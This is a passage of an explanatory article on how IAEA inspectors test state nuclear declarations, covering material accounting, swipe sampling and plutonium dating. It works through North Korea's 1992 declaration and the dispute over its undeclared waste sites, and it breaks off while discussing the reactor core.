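# How inspectors exposed false nuclear declarations in North Korea, Iraq and Iran, and what declarations of AI compute would need

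## What a state declares to the IAEA and how the declaration is tested

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body founded in 1957, uses nuclear safeguards to check whether states are keeping nuclear material out of weapons. Most safeguards are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty counts five parties as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons, declares its nuclear material to the IAEA and lets inspectors test the declaration. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

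North Korea, Iraq and Iran each gave the IAEA a false or incomplete declaration, and inspectors discovered this largely by comparing the declarations with dust, documents and photographs. Some proposals for governing AI would have states similarly declare their AI chips and what they run on them. Inspectors could check the nuclear declarations in good part because of physics, and whether anyone could check an AI declaration depends on how far the same conditions hold.

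### Two routes to bomb material

The hardest part of making a nuclear weapon is getting the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosive chain reaction. Both routes to it depend on isotopes, which are forms of one element whose atoms have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. Natural uranium is 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234, and only the uranium-235 can keep a chain reaction going. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress, common power reactors need fuel enriched to about 3 to 5 per cent. An explosion is impossible below 20 per cent, and an effective weapon needs far more. The IAEA divides low from highly enriched uranium at 20 per cent.

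The other route uses a reactor, where uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and decays into plutonium-239. The operator then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. This is called reprocessing, and one continuous run is a reprocessing campaign. The plutonium comes out as a mixture of isotopes. Their proportions depend on how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, and they keep changing afterwards because some isotopes decay (half of any plutonium-241 is gone in a little over 14 years). A laboratory can therefore work out a good deal about how and when the plutonium was made by measuring the isotope ratios.

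Enrichment and reprocessing plants both release traces of the material they handle. Even the best filters reduce these releases without stopping them, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. Enrichment plants release particles of enriched uranium and of depleted uranium, the leftover with most of its uranium-235 removed. Reprocessing plants release plutonium, which hardly occurs in nature, and the radioactive products of fission. By 1995 laboratories could identify the isotopes in less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium, and could analyse single particles a thousandth of a millimetre across. Removing every such particle from the walls and ventilation ducts is much harder for a government than trucking away its machines and burning its files.

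But this sensitivity also makes the results harder to interpret. Many of the same instruments pick up fallout from the bomb tests of the 1950s and 1960s, and a speck of enriched uranium proves only that somebody enriched it somewhere, possibly in another country.

### The safeguards agreement

A state's duty to declare comes from its comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model text is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. The state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful nuclear activities. It sends an initial report listing that material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect, then reports every change in its stocks. It also supplies the design of each facility so that inspectors know where to measure. These procedures exclude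 ore at the mine or in the mill, and apply in full once the uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel.

A declaration can be false because it is incorrect or because it is incomplete. Suppose a state declares ten drums of uranium powder holding 50 kg each. Inspectors can confirm that this is correct by weighing the drums and analysing the powder. If there is an eleventh drum in a building they have never entered, those measurements will still be right, but the declaration will be incomplete. To establish completeness, inspectors have to show that no undeclared material exists, and the best result they can get is a long search that found nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) states that inspectors might demonstrate a violation beyond doubt but can never definitively establish compliance.

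Until 1991 inspectors hardly tried to test whether declarations were complete, though they arguably had the legal basis to do so. The model agreement gives the IAEA both the right and the obligation to ensure safeguards on *all* material, and John Carlson, who ran Australia's safeguards office for 21 years, interprets this as covering undeclared material too in *IAEA Safeguards in North Korea* (2020). But the agreement's detailed rules restrict inspections. Routine inspectors may go only to "strategic points" agreed in advance, normally after a day's or a week's notice, and the agency may ask only for the minimum of information it needs. In practice an inspector could visit one building regularly for years with no access to the building next door. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the IAEA expected national intelligence services to find any secret plants, and had neither the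 political backing nor the money to look for them itself. The discovery of Iraq's hidden programme after the 1991 Gulf War discredited this reliance on intelligence services, and in 1993 the IAEA began a reform, Programme 93+2, meant to let it verify that declarations were complete as well as correct.

### The material balance

For declared material the basic test is bookkeeping. Inspectors divide a state's nuclear plants into material balance areas and, for each area and each period (typically a year), calculate the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

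MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The bracket is the amount that should be present according to the records, and the last term is the measured amount. MUF should be exactly zero for material in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. It is almost never zero for powder, liquid or gas, because every weighing and chemical analysis has an error and some material sticks to the pipes.

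Take an invented plant that turns plutonium powder into reactor fuel.

| | Amount (kg) | Standard error (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 20.0 | 0.1 |
| Additions | 100.0 | 0.5 |
| Removals | 90.0 | 0.5 |
| Closing stock | 29.2 | 0.1 |

According to the books, the closing stock should be 30.0 kg, but the measured stock is 29.2 kg, so MUF is 0.8 kg. If the four errors are independent, their combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(0.01 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.01), or about 0.72 kg. A gap of 0.8 kg is barely more than one standard error, and measurement error alone would often produce a gap that large. If the measured stock had been 27.0 kg, MUF would be 3.0 kg, more than four standard errors, and measurement error would not be a believable explanation. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* gives two or three standard errors as the usual threshold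 for treating a gap as significant. Inspectors still have to investigate a significant gap, because the missing plutonium may have gone to a weapons laboratory or may be lying in a filter.

The IAEA uses the significant quantity to judge how much missing material matters. This is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out, allowing for losses during manufacture. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if everything else were ready. Its timeliness goals set the longest that an abrupt diversion should go undetected, and are broadly based on those estimates.

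| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert into bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

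The significant quantity is fixed, while measurement error grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected error of 1 per cent for the plutonium balance of a reprocessing plant. At a plant that separates 800 kg a year, that is 8 kg, a whole significant quantity. If the alarm is set at two standard errors, a theft of 8 kg in a year would trigger it only about one time in six. The Office of Technology Assessment also concluded in 1995 that conventional accounting could not reliably detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium a year from a plant handling much more than 100 tons of used fuel.

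All of this assumes that the records are honest and that a thief hopes to hide the loss within the measurement error. A state can also falsify the records by leaving a container on the list after emptying it, and inspectors can detect this only by opening containers and measuring what is inside. The IAEA decides how many containers to measure, n, with the formula n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), where N is the total number of containers, D is the smallest number a thief would have to empty to get a significant quantity, and β is the chance inspectors will accept of missing all the emptied ones. If a store has 100 containers with 2 kg of plutonium each, a thief would have to empty four to get a significant quantity, which is 8 kg. Inspectors must measure 44 containers to have a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of those four. A thief could also get 8 kg by taking 80 grams from each of the 100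 containers, which would leave none of them empty, so some of the measurements must be precise enough to detect small losses.

### Evidence from outside the accounts

Even a perfect material balance cannot reveal an undeclared plant, so inspectors compare the declaration with several kinds of evidence, beginning with their own measurements of the declared material. They weigh it, identify its isotopes from the gamma rays it emits, count neutrons to estimate plutonium, and send small samples to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. If they work without interruption, the inspectors have continuity of knowledge and do not need to measure everything again.

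Environmental samples can show activities that the accounts leave out. Inspectors usually take them by wiping surfaces with a cloth, which is called a swipe, and most of the procedure exists to keep stray dust off the cloth. Technicians assemble the sampling kits in a clean room. At the site, one inspector wipes a surface, such as a machine casing or a window ledge, while an assistant avoids touching the cloth. Before they go in, the assistant may take a swipe from the team's own hands and clothing so that the laboratory can later rule out particles the inspectors carried in. The team takes several swipes from the same spot.

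The laboratory first measures how radioactive the swipe is and checks it for uranium or plutonium. Analysts can then dissolve the whole cloth and measure the average isotope ratio, which is called bulk analysis, or pick out single particles and measure each one. If a cloth held a thousand particles of uranium enriched to 4 per cent and ten particles of the same size enriched to 90 per cent, bulk analysis would give an average of just under 5 per cent, which looks like ordinary reactor fuel. Particle analysis would clearly show the ten highly enriched particles.

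To find them, analysts can spread the dust on a film and expose it to neutrons. Particles containing fissile atoms leave tracks in the film. The analysts then remove those particles and measure them one at a time in a mass spectrometer, an instrument that sorts atoms by weight. In another method, a beam of ions knocks atoms off a single particle and into the spectrometer. Both methods give the isotope ratio of each particle, which inspectors can compare with what the state says it did in that room.

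Records are hard to fake because they have to agree with one another and with records kept by others. Inspectors can use a reactor's operating log, which records its heat output over time, to calculate how much plutonium the fuel should contain. The IAEA matches one state's reported uranium exports against other states' reported imports. Trying to buy specialised equipment abroad can leave invoices with suppliers, and sometimes a record of a refused export licence.

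The IAEA also uses satellite images, many of them commercial, and third-party information, meaning material about one state that another government, an organisation or an individual volunteers. The IAEA says that what states report and what inspectors collect make up the great majority of the information it uses, but inspectors can learn from outside information which undeclared building to visit. The IAEA is not an intelligence organisation, as the Office of Technology Assessment stresses, and it can find well-hidden activities only if member states share what they know and its own staff can judge whether that is true. A government that supplies a tip may be mistaken or may have its own reasons for supplying it.

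### What the IAEA can do with a doubt

The IAEA's mildest response to an inconsistency is to ask the state about it. Under the agency's model agreement, a state must amplify or clarify any report on request, and many inconsistencies are resolved when the state corrects a figure or finds a missing document.

If the state's explanations remain inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which may cover information or places beyond the agreed strategic points. This power is limited because the agency must first consult the state and gets access "in agreement with the State". A dispute over the need for access can go to arbitration, unless the Board of Governors, the IAEA's 35-member governing body, decides that action is essential and urgent and calls on the state to act without delay. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993.

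The Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in May 1997, gives inspectors easier access. A state that adopts it declares much more: nuclear research that involves no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, uranium mines, and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors also gain "complementary access", which lets them go to any place on a nuclear site to make sure that nothing undeclared is there, and to other locations to resolve a question or an inconsistency. They give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site where they are already working. They may not use this access to check everything routinely, and the state can shield commercial secrets. At some locations, a state that cannot admit inspectors may offer another place or another way to settle the question.

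No state has to adopt the Protocol, but whether it does affects what the IAEA can conclude. According to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*, 131 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol at the end of 2020. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 72 of them. For the other 59, and for 44 states with an agreement but no Protocol, it concluded only that the declared material was in peaceful use.

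After inspection, the decisions are political. The Board can find a state in non-compliance with its agreement. It can also act on the lesser finding that the agency is "not able to verify" that no material has gone to weapons. This second finding doesn't require inspectors to prove that a bomb programme exists, and a state cannot avoid it simply by keeping them out, although the Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to offer reassurance. After either finding, the Board can report the state to the United Nations Security Council. The IAEA cannot force a state to admit inspectors, but the Council can make binding demands and ultimately authorise military force, if enough of its members agree and none of the five permanent members, which are also the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, casts a veto.

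## North Korea, 1992: plutonium that did not match its declared history

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement in force within 18 months, but it took more than six years. According to *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Leventhal and Dolley, 1994), the IAEA was partly to blame because it first sent the wrong form and then gave the government another 18 months to complete the right one. The agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and North Korea delivered its initial report on 4 May.

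Until then the agency had officially known only of a small research reactor supplied by the Soviet Union and a laboratory device for studying chain reactions. *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997) lists the other facilities that North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea (DPRK), declared in its initial report. The country had built its own reactor, with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, at Yongbyon, a nuclear centre about 100 km north of the capital. It was building two much larger reactors, and it had a fuel plant and a "Radiochemical Laboratory". The working reactor ran on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry off the heat. Britain had made the plutonium for its first bombs in reactors of essentially this type.

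Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, toured the sites from 11 to 16 May. The Radiochemical Laboratory was a building 180 metres long and six storeys high. Blix judged it about 80 per cent complete, with 40 per cent of its equipment in place, and said the finished plant would count as a reprocessing plant. *North Korea's Nuclear Program* (Froscher, 2019), a history by a former CIA analyst, reports that the North Koreans then surprised the agency by saying the plant had already operated.

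### What North Korea declared

North Korean officials said that operators had removed some fuel rods with broken casings from the 5-megawatt reactor, and that the laboratory had reprocessed them in a single campaign in March 1990. Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, reports that the rods held about 130 grams of plutonium, of which North Korea said it had recovered about 90 grams and lost about 40 grams in waste and equipment. But Lewis, in *North Korean Reprocessing Campaigns*, gives 62 grams recovered from about 90 grams in 86 broken rods. Both accounts put the loss at about 31 per cent, which Albright considers high but possible for a plant that has just started up. The officials also said that their scientists had separated a few grams of plutonium in another building in 1975, from fuel irradiated in the Soviet-supplied research reactor.

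The 90 grams did not look alarming, since it was little more than a hundredth of the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg. In Albright's version the account also balanced on paper, with 130 grams going in, 90 coming out as product and 40 ending up as waste, so an inspector who checked only the material balance would have found nothing wrong.

But North Korea had also declared where the plutonium came from and when it was separated. If it all came from one set of rods in one campaign, any plutonium dust at the end of the production line should be the same age. The plutonium left in the waste should have the same isotope ratios as the product, and those ratios should fit the time the rods had spent in the reactor. Inspectors could test these predictions without knowing how much plutonium North Korea had.

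### The samples

At the Radiochemical Laboratory, inspectors sampled the separated plutonium, material caught in the processing equipment and several kinds of waste. The most radioactive waste was the solution of fission products left after the plant extracted the uranium and plutonium. The operators were willing to help but had no proper way of drawing this solution, so they had to improvise, and North Korean officials told the IAEA that some operators received excessive doses of radiation. Inspectors also took swipes from surfaces inside and near the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets with built-in gloves where workers turned the purified plutonium solution into solid oxide.

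The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf and affiliated laboratories in Europe and the United States analysed the samples. According to Froscher, the United States and other countries also lent experts to help evaluate the environmental samples. The laboratories analysed the swipes with a particle-analysis method that specialists had developed for Iraq after the Gulf War. Albright writes that it could detect a few femtograms of plutonium (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram).

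Albright (2000) said in a talk, *Presentations by David Albright*, that the methods had caught the North Koreans by surprise and that traditional safeguards might have missed the discrepancies. The physicist Peter Zimmerman made much the same point in an April 1993 Christian Science Monitor article, *North Korea's Nuclear Project Is Seen as Threat*. North Korea may have let the inspectors into the glove-box area because it did not expect these methods. In July 1992, the results started to conflict with the declaration.

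### Dating the plutonium

A small part of the plutonium in used fuel (less than 0.5 per cent in fuel from this reactor) is plutonium-241, which decays into a different element, americium-241. Reprocessing sends most of the americium into the waste with the fission products, so freshly purified plutonium contains almost none. Americium then builds up in the plutonium at a known rate, so a laboratory can work out the date of separation from the amount present. The swipes had to come from the product end of the plant because the waste contains a lot of americium from the start.

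Let P be the number of plutonium-241 atoms in a sample, A the number of americium-241 atoms, and t the years since separation. The half-life of plutonium-241 is about 14.33 years, which gives a decay rate of p = ln 2 / 14.33 = 0.0484 per year. The half-life of americium-241 is about 433 years, so its decay rate is a = ln 2 / 433 = 0.0016 per year. If the sample starts with P₀ atoms of plutonium-241, the number left after t years is:

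P = P₀ × e^(−pt)

Each plutonium-241 atom that decays adds one atom of americium, and a little of the americium decays in turn, so dA/dt = pP − aA. If there is no americium at the start, the solution is:

A = P₀ × p/(p − a) × (e^(−at) − e^(−pt))

Dividing the second equation by the first gives the ratio that the laboratory measures:

A/P = p/(p − a) × (e^((p − a)t) − 1) ≈ 1.034 × (e^(0.0468t) − 1)

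The starting amount, P₀, cancels out, so the method works on a sample as small as a speck of dust. For the same reason, inspectors cannot use the date to work out how much plutonium the plant separated.

The IAEA did not publish its measurements, so the figures in this table are only illustrative. They show what the equation predicts for samples measured in mid-1992.

| Years since separation | Year of separation | Americium-241 atoms per 100 atoms of plutonium-241 |
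|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1991 | 5 |
| 2 | 1990 | 10 |
| 3 | 1989 | 16 |

In 1994, Albright used a simpler equation that ignores the decay of the americium and takes the half-life of plutonium-241 as 13.2 years. It would make a two-year-old sample look about two months too young, which is much too small an error to confuse one year's campaign with the next.

A speck of plutonium is much harder to date than to detect because it contains so few atoms to measure. A femtogram of plutonium contains about 2.5 million atoms. In this case, at most 12,500 or so of them would be plutonium-241, and only about 600 of those turn into americium in the first year.

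According to Albright, the IAEA's results were consistent with North Korea having separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, but North Korea had declared only the 1990 separation. The Christian Science Monitor and Leventhal and Dolley both reported that the agency had concluded North Korea separated plutonium on at least three occasions. North Korea denied this.

### What can mislead the clock

Poor purification leaves americium in plutonium, which makes the plutonium look older than it is. If the plant left 2 atoms of americium for every 100 of plutonium-241, the plutonium would seem about 1.4 years old after one year. A new plant that lost 31 per cent of its plutonium might well have purified the rest badly. With about 5 atoms left per 100, plutonium from 1990 would look as if it came from 1989, but poor purification could not make it look as if it came from 1991.

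Dust from different years can also settle on the same surface, and the laboratory then measures an average. If half of the plutonium-241 on a swipe came from 1989 and half from 1991, the swipe would date to 1990, the year North Korea declared. Analysts can reduce this problem by measuring small particles separately. Mixing can hide a campaign or create a false one between two real ones, but it cannot produce a date earlier than the oldest dust or later than the youngest.

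Cleaning was a more serious worry because it could shift the date in either direction. The operators had cleaned the insides of the glove boxes with solvents, which in theory could remove more americium than plutonium, or the reverse. The IAEA checked this by sampling nearby areas where nobody had ever used the solvents, and found the same type of inconsistency. Albright reports that the agency was confident North Korea had carried out more campaigns than it declared, though he does not regard the result as incontrovertible.

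Purifying plutonium again also resets the date that inspectors measure. If the operators had put some of their 90 grams through the last stages of the plant a second time in 1991, the dust would date from 1991 even though they had dissolved no new fuel. That operation would have been undeclared but fairly harmless, and it would not explain the 1989 date. The dates are therefore good evidence that the declared history was wrong, but much weaker evidence that North Korea had hidden plutonium.

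### Waste and product from different fuel

The evidence that North Korea had processed other fuel came from plutonium-240. This isotope forms when plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its share of the plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. Chemical separation leaves that share practically unchanged, because isotopes of the same element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The plutonium product and the traces left in the waste should therefore have matching shares of plutonium-240 if they came from the same rods.

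According to Albright, the plutonium that North Korea presented as its product had a different share of plutonium-240 from the traces in the waste and glove boxes, which implied that the plant had processed additional fuel rods. He said in 2000 that the plutonium in some waste tanks also did not match that in others. An IAEA official quoted by Lewis compared the mismatch between product and waste to being handed a pair of gloves, one red and one green. There had to be other waste that matched the product and other plutonium that matched the waste.

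North Korea replied that waste from the 1975 separation had mixed with the newer waste. This is a reasonable explanation for a waste tank, since research-reactor fuel could well contain a different share of plutonium-240, but it depends on the amounts. If the old waste contained 1 gram of plutonium with 10 per cent plutonium-240, and it mixed evenly with the 40 grams that North Korea said it lost in 1990, at 2.4 per cent, the average would rise only to about 2.6 per cent. The same gram in a tank with very little new waste would have a much larger effect. North Korea could have supported its explanation with records of what went into each tank, but it provided few operating records.

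The explanation does not work for the glove boxes, which handled purified plutonium. The 1975 separation took place in a different building, the Isotope Production Laboratory, years before the Radiochemical Laboratory existed, and old waste had no obvious way of getting from there to the glove boxes.

Contamination from 1975 also cannot explain all the americium dates. Plutonium purified in 1975 would have had about 126 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241 by 1992. If one in twenty of the plutonium-241 atoms on a swipe had come from that old material, plutonium from 1990 would have seemed to date from 1989. Contamination might therefore conceivably explain the earliest date, if the old material had somehow reached the glove boxes. It could not explain any date after 1990, because adding older material cannot make a sample look younger.

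### Fuel with too much irradiation

The IAEA also used the share of plutonium-240 to work out how heavily the reactor had irradiated the fuel. Engineers measure irradiation as burn-up, the heat that each tonne of fuel has produced, in megawatt-days per tonne. At low burn-up, a reactor of this type produces about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat.

According to Albright, the plutonium in the IAEA's samples was slightly more than 97.5 per cent plutonium-239 and about 2.25 to 2.5 per cent plutonium-240. He estimated from American studies of similar reactors that this composition corresponds to a burn-up of roughly 300 to 330 megawatt-days per tonne, which would produce 270 to 300 grams of plutonium in each tonne of fuel. The IAEA calculated that the fuel had been irradiated more than North Korea had declared. If so, each rod had contained more plutonium than the declaration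 implied.

The declared burn-up is not public, but Lewis's figures allow a rough estimate. Each rod weighed about 6.2 kg, so 86 rods contained about 530 kg of uranium. If they held 90 grams of plutonium, that is about 170 grams per tonne, which corresponds to a burn-up of about 190 megawatt-days per tonne. At the burn-up that Albright derived from the samples, the same rods would have held about 150 grams. The difference is in the direction the IAEA reported, but it is only about 60 grams, too little for a bomb. North Korea could have separated kilograms of plutonium only if it had reprocessed many more rods.

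North Korea said that the IAEA had not properly allowed for uneven irradiation. This was a serious objection, because fuel near the centre of such a reactor has several times the burn-up of fuel at the edge, so a few damaged rods can differ a lot from the average. North Korea also said that its control rods had been set in an asymmetrical pattern in the early years, which reduced the flow of neutrons on one side of the core. Albright mentions that impurities in the fuel might have had a similar effect. North Korea again produced no operating records to support its account.

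Uneven irradiation could explain why the damaged rods had a higher burn-up than expected. It might also explain some of the difference between waste and product, if the operators had dissolved lightly and heavily irradiated rods in separate batches. It does not explain the americium dates, because a rod's position in the reactor does not affect when the operators separated its plutonium. Albright reports that some American and IAEA officials thought a few of the inconsistencies would disappear if North Korea's account of the reactor was true, but that others, particularly those based on the glove-box measurements, would remain.

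The official account, *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), leaves out the isotope figures and the americium dates. It states that the product did not fit the declared irradiation history, and that the product, the waste and that history were "mutually inconsistent". North Korea could not have solved this by correcting a single number, because a new burn-up figure that fitted the product would still have left the waste unexplained.

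The IAEA asked North Korea for more samples and for operating records. At the end of November 1992, IAEA officials discussed their concerns in detail with North Korea's Minister of Atomic Energy, Choi Hak Gun, in Vienna. An inspection team received some further information in January 1993, but no satisfactory explanation or adequate documents. In March, Choi wrote to Blix denying that the inconsistencies existed and claiming that Blix had conceded an inspection could contain mistakes. The last consultations took place in September 1993, and in 1994 the IAEA reported that the inconsistencies were unchanged.

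### Grams or kilograms

The inspectors came up with two scenarios that could explain their results. North Korea might have reprocessed more fuel from the Soviet-supplied research reactor than it had admitted, which Albright reports would have produced at most a few tens of grams of extra plutonium. Or it might have removed more rods from the 5-megawatt reactor and reprocessed them at the Radiochemical Laboratory, which could have produced several kilograms.

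Both scenarios fitted because the laboratories had measured ratios rather than amounts. If a plant processes 10 grams of plutonium one year and 10 kg from identical fuel the next, both campaigns leave dust with the same isotopes, and the americium in it builds up at the same rate. The samples could show that there had been other fuel and other campaigns, but not how large those campaigns were. Albright said in 2000 that the samples also could not show which reactor the extra plutonium came from. In January 1993 the agency's officials told North Korea that they could not exclude either reactor as the source, and that the undeclared plutonium might amount to "grams or kilograms".

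To estimate how large the second scenario could be, analysts had to look beyond the samples and ask how much fuel North Korea might have removed. Its best opportunity was a long reactor shutdown in 1989, which Les Aspin, the US Secretary of Defense, said lasted 100 days and another American official later put closer to 70. According to Leventhal and Dolley, North Korea said it had removed the damaged rods during this shutdown, so the dispute was over how many other rods it had removed. North Korea insisted that nearly all of the original core was still in the reactor.

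Albright used British reactors of a similar design to estimate how much fuel North Korea could have replaced during the 70-day shutdown. If North Korea had one unloading machine that worked as fast as a British one, it could have removed about 0.75 tonnes of fuel a day. It would have needed about 65 days to empty the core, which held about 48 tonnes, and between 100 and 130 days in total to empty and refill it. At that rate, 70 days would have been enough to replace one-half to two-thirds of the core. Two machines would have been faster, and Albright did not know how many North Korea had at the time, so he put the possible range at 25 to 50 tonnes.

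He then multiplied this by the plutonium content he had derived from the samples, about 0.285 kg per tonne, and got 7 to 14 kg. After a 10 per cent reprocessing loss, North Korea would have had about 6 to 13 kg, enough for one or perhaps two weapons. The samples supplied only the plutonium content, while the tonnage, which determined whether the total was trivial or enough for a bomb, came from the length of a shutdown and a comparison with British machinery.

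The upper end also requires the reactor to have run rather well. For the whole core to contain 14 kg by 1989, the reactor would have had to operate at full power about 55 per cent of the time since 1986, but an American official told Albright that it had run poorly for its first year and a half. The lower end is easier to believe because it requires full power only 35 to 40 per cent of the time. Operators who unload part of a core usually take the most irradiated fuel first, so they could have removed 7 kg in half of the fuel when the whole core contained only about 10 kg.

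To choose between the scenarios, the IAEA needed evidence of how much fuel North Korea had reprocessed. The reactor's complete operating records might have provided it. The waste might have too, because dissolving 25 tonnes of fuel leaves far more fission products to store than dissolving half a tonne, so the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites at Yongbyon.

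## North Korea, 1992 to 2008: the waste sites and the question left open

Inspectors could have used the waste to work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated, because fission products build up in step with plutonium. For each megawatt-day of heat, the Yongbyon reactor split about a gram of uranium and plutonium, which left almost the same weight of fission products, and made about 0.9 grams of plutonium. Producing the 130 grams of plutonium in the declared rods would therefore have left roughly 150 grams of fission products. Producing the 7 to 14 kg that North Korea might have removed in 1989 would have left 8 to 16 kg, or 50 to 100 times as much. Some of these products last for decades (half of the caesium-137 remains after 30 years). Operators can make separate reprocessing campaigns harder to tell apart by mixing their waste, but this does not change the total amount of fission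 products.

Albright said in 2000 that the waste in the Radiochemical Laboratory was consistent with the declaration. He presumably meant the quantity, since the isotopes did not match. If North Korea had reprocessed much more fuel, it must have put the waste somewhere else.

### Two camouflaged sites

In autumn 1992, according to Albright, member states began giving the IAEA information about two camouflaged sites near the laboratory. American satellites had photographed both sites for years, so analysts could compare images from before and after the changes.

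The "Old Waste Site" was an outdoor store that analysts linked to the Soviet-supplied research reactor. Early images showed a concrete structure with a distinctive pattern of round and square holes for liquid and solid waste. The Soviet Union had helped other buyers of its research reactors build similar stores, including one at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Later images showed the Yongbyon site covered with earth and landscaped. 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) reports that North Korea also buried the access road and claimed that the site was not nuclear. The waste store that North Korea did declare was across the road. It was new and barely used, even though the research reactor had been running for at least 15 years and must have produced waste.

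The other site, Building 500, was 50 metres long and stood about 150 metres east of the laboratory, behind a small ridge. Early images showed two storeys but later ones showed only one, because workers had piled earth around the lower storey. The images also showed two trenches between the building and the laboratory, which suggested that workers had laid pipes. Albright dated the trenches to the winter of 1991–92, just before inspections began.

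Waste from the research reactor would mainly have helped inspectors test whether North Korea had hidden a few tens of grams of plutonium. Pipes from the reprocessing plant fed tanks under Building 500, and the waste in those tanks could have shown whether North Korea had hidden kilograms.

### What inspectors saw in September 1992

Inspectors had already been inside Building 500 when this dispute began. After Blix's tour in May 1992, North Korea had invited IAEA officials to visit any site, declared or not. Albright said that when inspectors asked to see the building, their hosts took them on a Friday to a coal plant south of it and refused to go further, then gave in the following Monday. The IAEA dates its two visits to 11 and 14 September, which were a Friday and a Monday.

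The inspectors had to leave their equipment at a checkpoint, and military officers escorted them. They saw what looked like a one-storey military storehouse, with freshly moved earth banked around it. They saw no sign of a basement, and some of them doubted the building had anything to do with waste.

Albright's two accounts differ on how much the inspectors knew. In 1994 he wrote that they visited before the IAEA received the intelligence. In 2000 he said that the United States had already told them where to go, and that the floor slabs looked as they would expect in a two-storey building. According to the IAEA's own report, which falls between the two, the agency already had reason to connect the site with waste but learned of the underground level from "subsequent information". Whichever account is right, a walk around the upper floor without instruments was poor evidence that nothing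 lay below.

### The special inspection request

At the Vienna meeting that began on 30 November 1992, the IAEA asked to return to Building 500 and take samples from the lower level. In January 1993 its officials told North Korea where the Old Waste Site was and asked to go there. North Korea refused both visits, objecting that these were military sites with no nuclear role and that the IAEA had relied on third-party information, in this case American intelligence.

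The agency replied that a military site was not exempt if there was reason to think access was relevant to safeguards. It later offered to discuss arrangements to protect military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. It defended its use of the intelligence by saying that its own samples and North Korea's statements had raised the doubt, and that it could not then ignore what it knew about the two sites.

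The dates support this answer. The inconsistencies emerged in July 1992, before information about the camouflaged sites began to arrive that autumn. But inspectors could not learn from the samples where to look for the missing waste. The IAEA depended for that on the United States, which was still technically at war with North Korea. An American mistake or deception could have sent inspectors to a harmless military building, although an inspection would probably have exposed the error.

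On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested a special inspection of both sites, along with historical operating and waste disposal records. Albright recalled that special inspections had been used about three times before, never in a hostile country. Choi came to Vienna for talks on 20 and 21 February, but they made no real progress.

Officials then showed the Board of Governors the satellite images. They showed the waste area, and later the same ground covered with earth and grass and planted with trees. The former inspector Demetrius Perricos recalls the presentation in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of recorded conversations from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. On 25 February the Board decided that access was "essential and urgent" and told Blix to report back within a month.

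On 10 March North Korea replied that it was still considering whether to admit inspectors, citing a military exercise by the United States and South Korea. Two days later it announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, which requires three months' notice. Blix answered that the safeguards agreement remained in force until the withdrawal took effect. On 1 April the Board found that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had gone to weapons. It reported both findings to the Security Council.

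The Board based its finding of non-compliance on North Korea's refusal to give access, so it did not have to decide whether the hidden plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms, or whether there was waste under Building 500.

The Security Council called on North Korea to comply on 11 May, and on 11 June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, a day before it would have taken effect. According to Blix's September report, in the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), North Korea then let inspectors service their cameras and seals but restricted their other work and still refused the special inspection.

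### The record in the reactor core

Inspectors could also test North Korea's account by examining the fuel still in the 5-megawatt reactor. North Korea said nearly all of it had been there since 1986. If operators had replaced much of the core in 1989, the replacement rods would have spent only five years in the reactor and should have had a lower burn-up than rods left in the same positions for eight.

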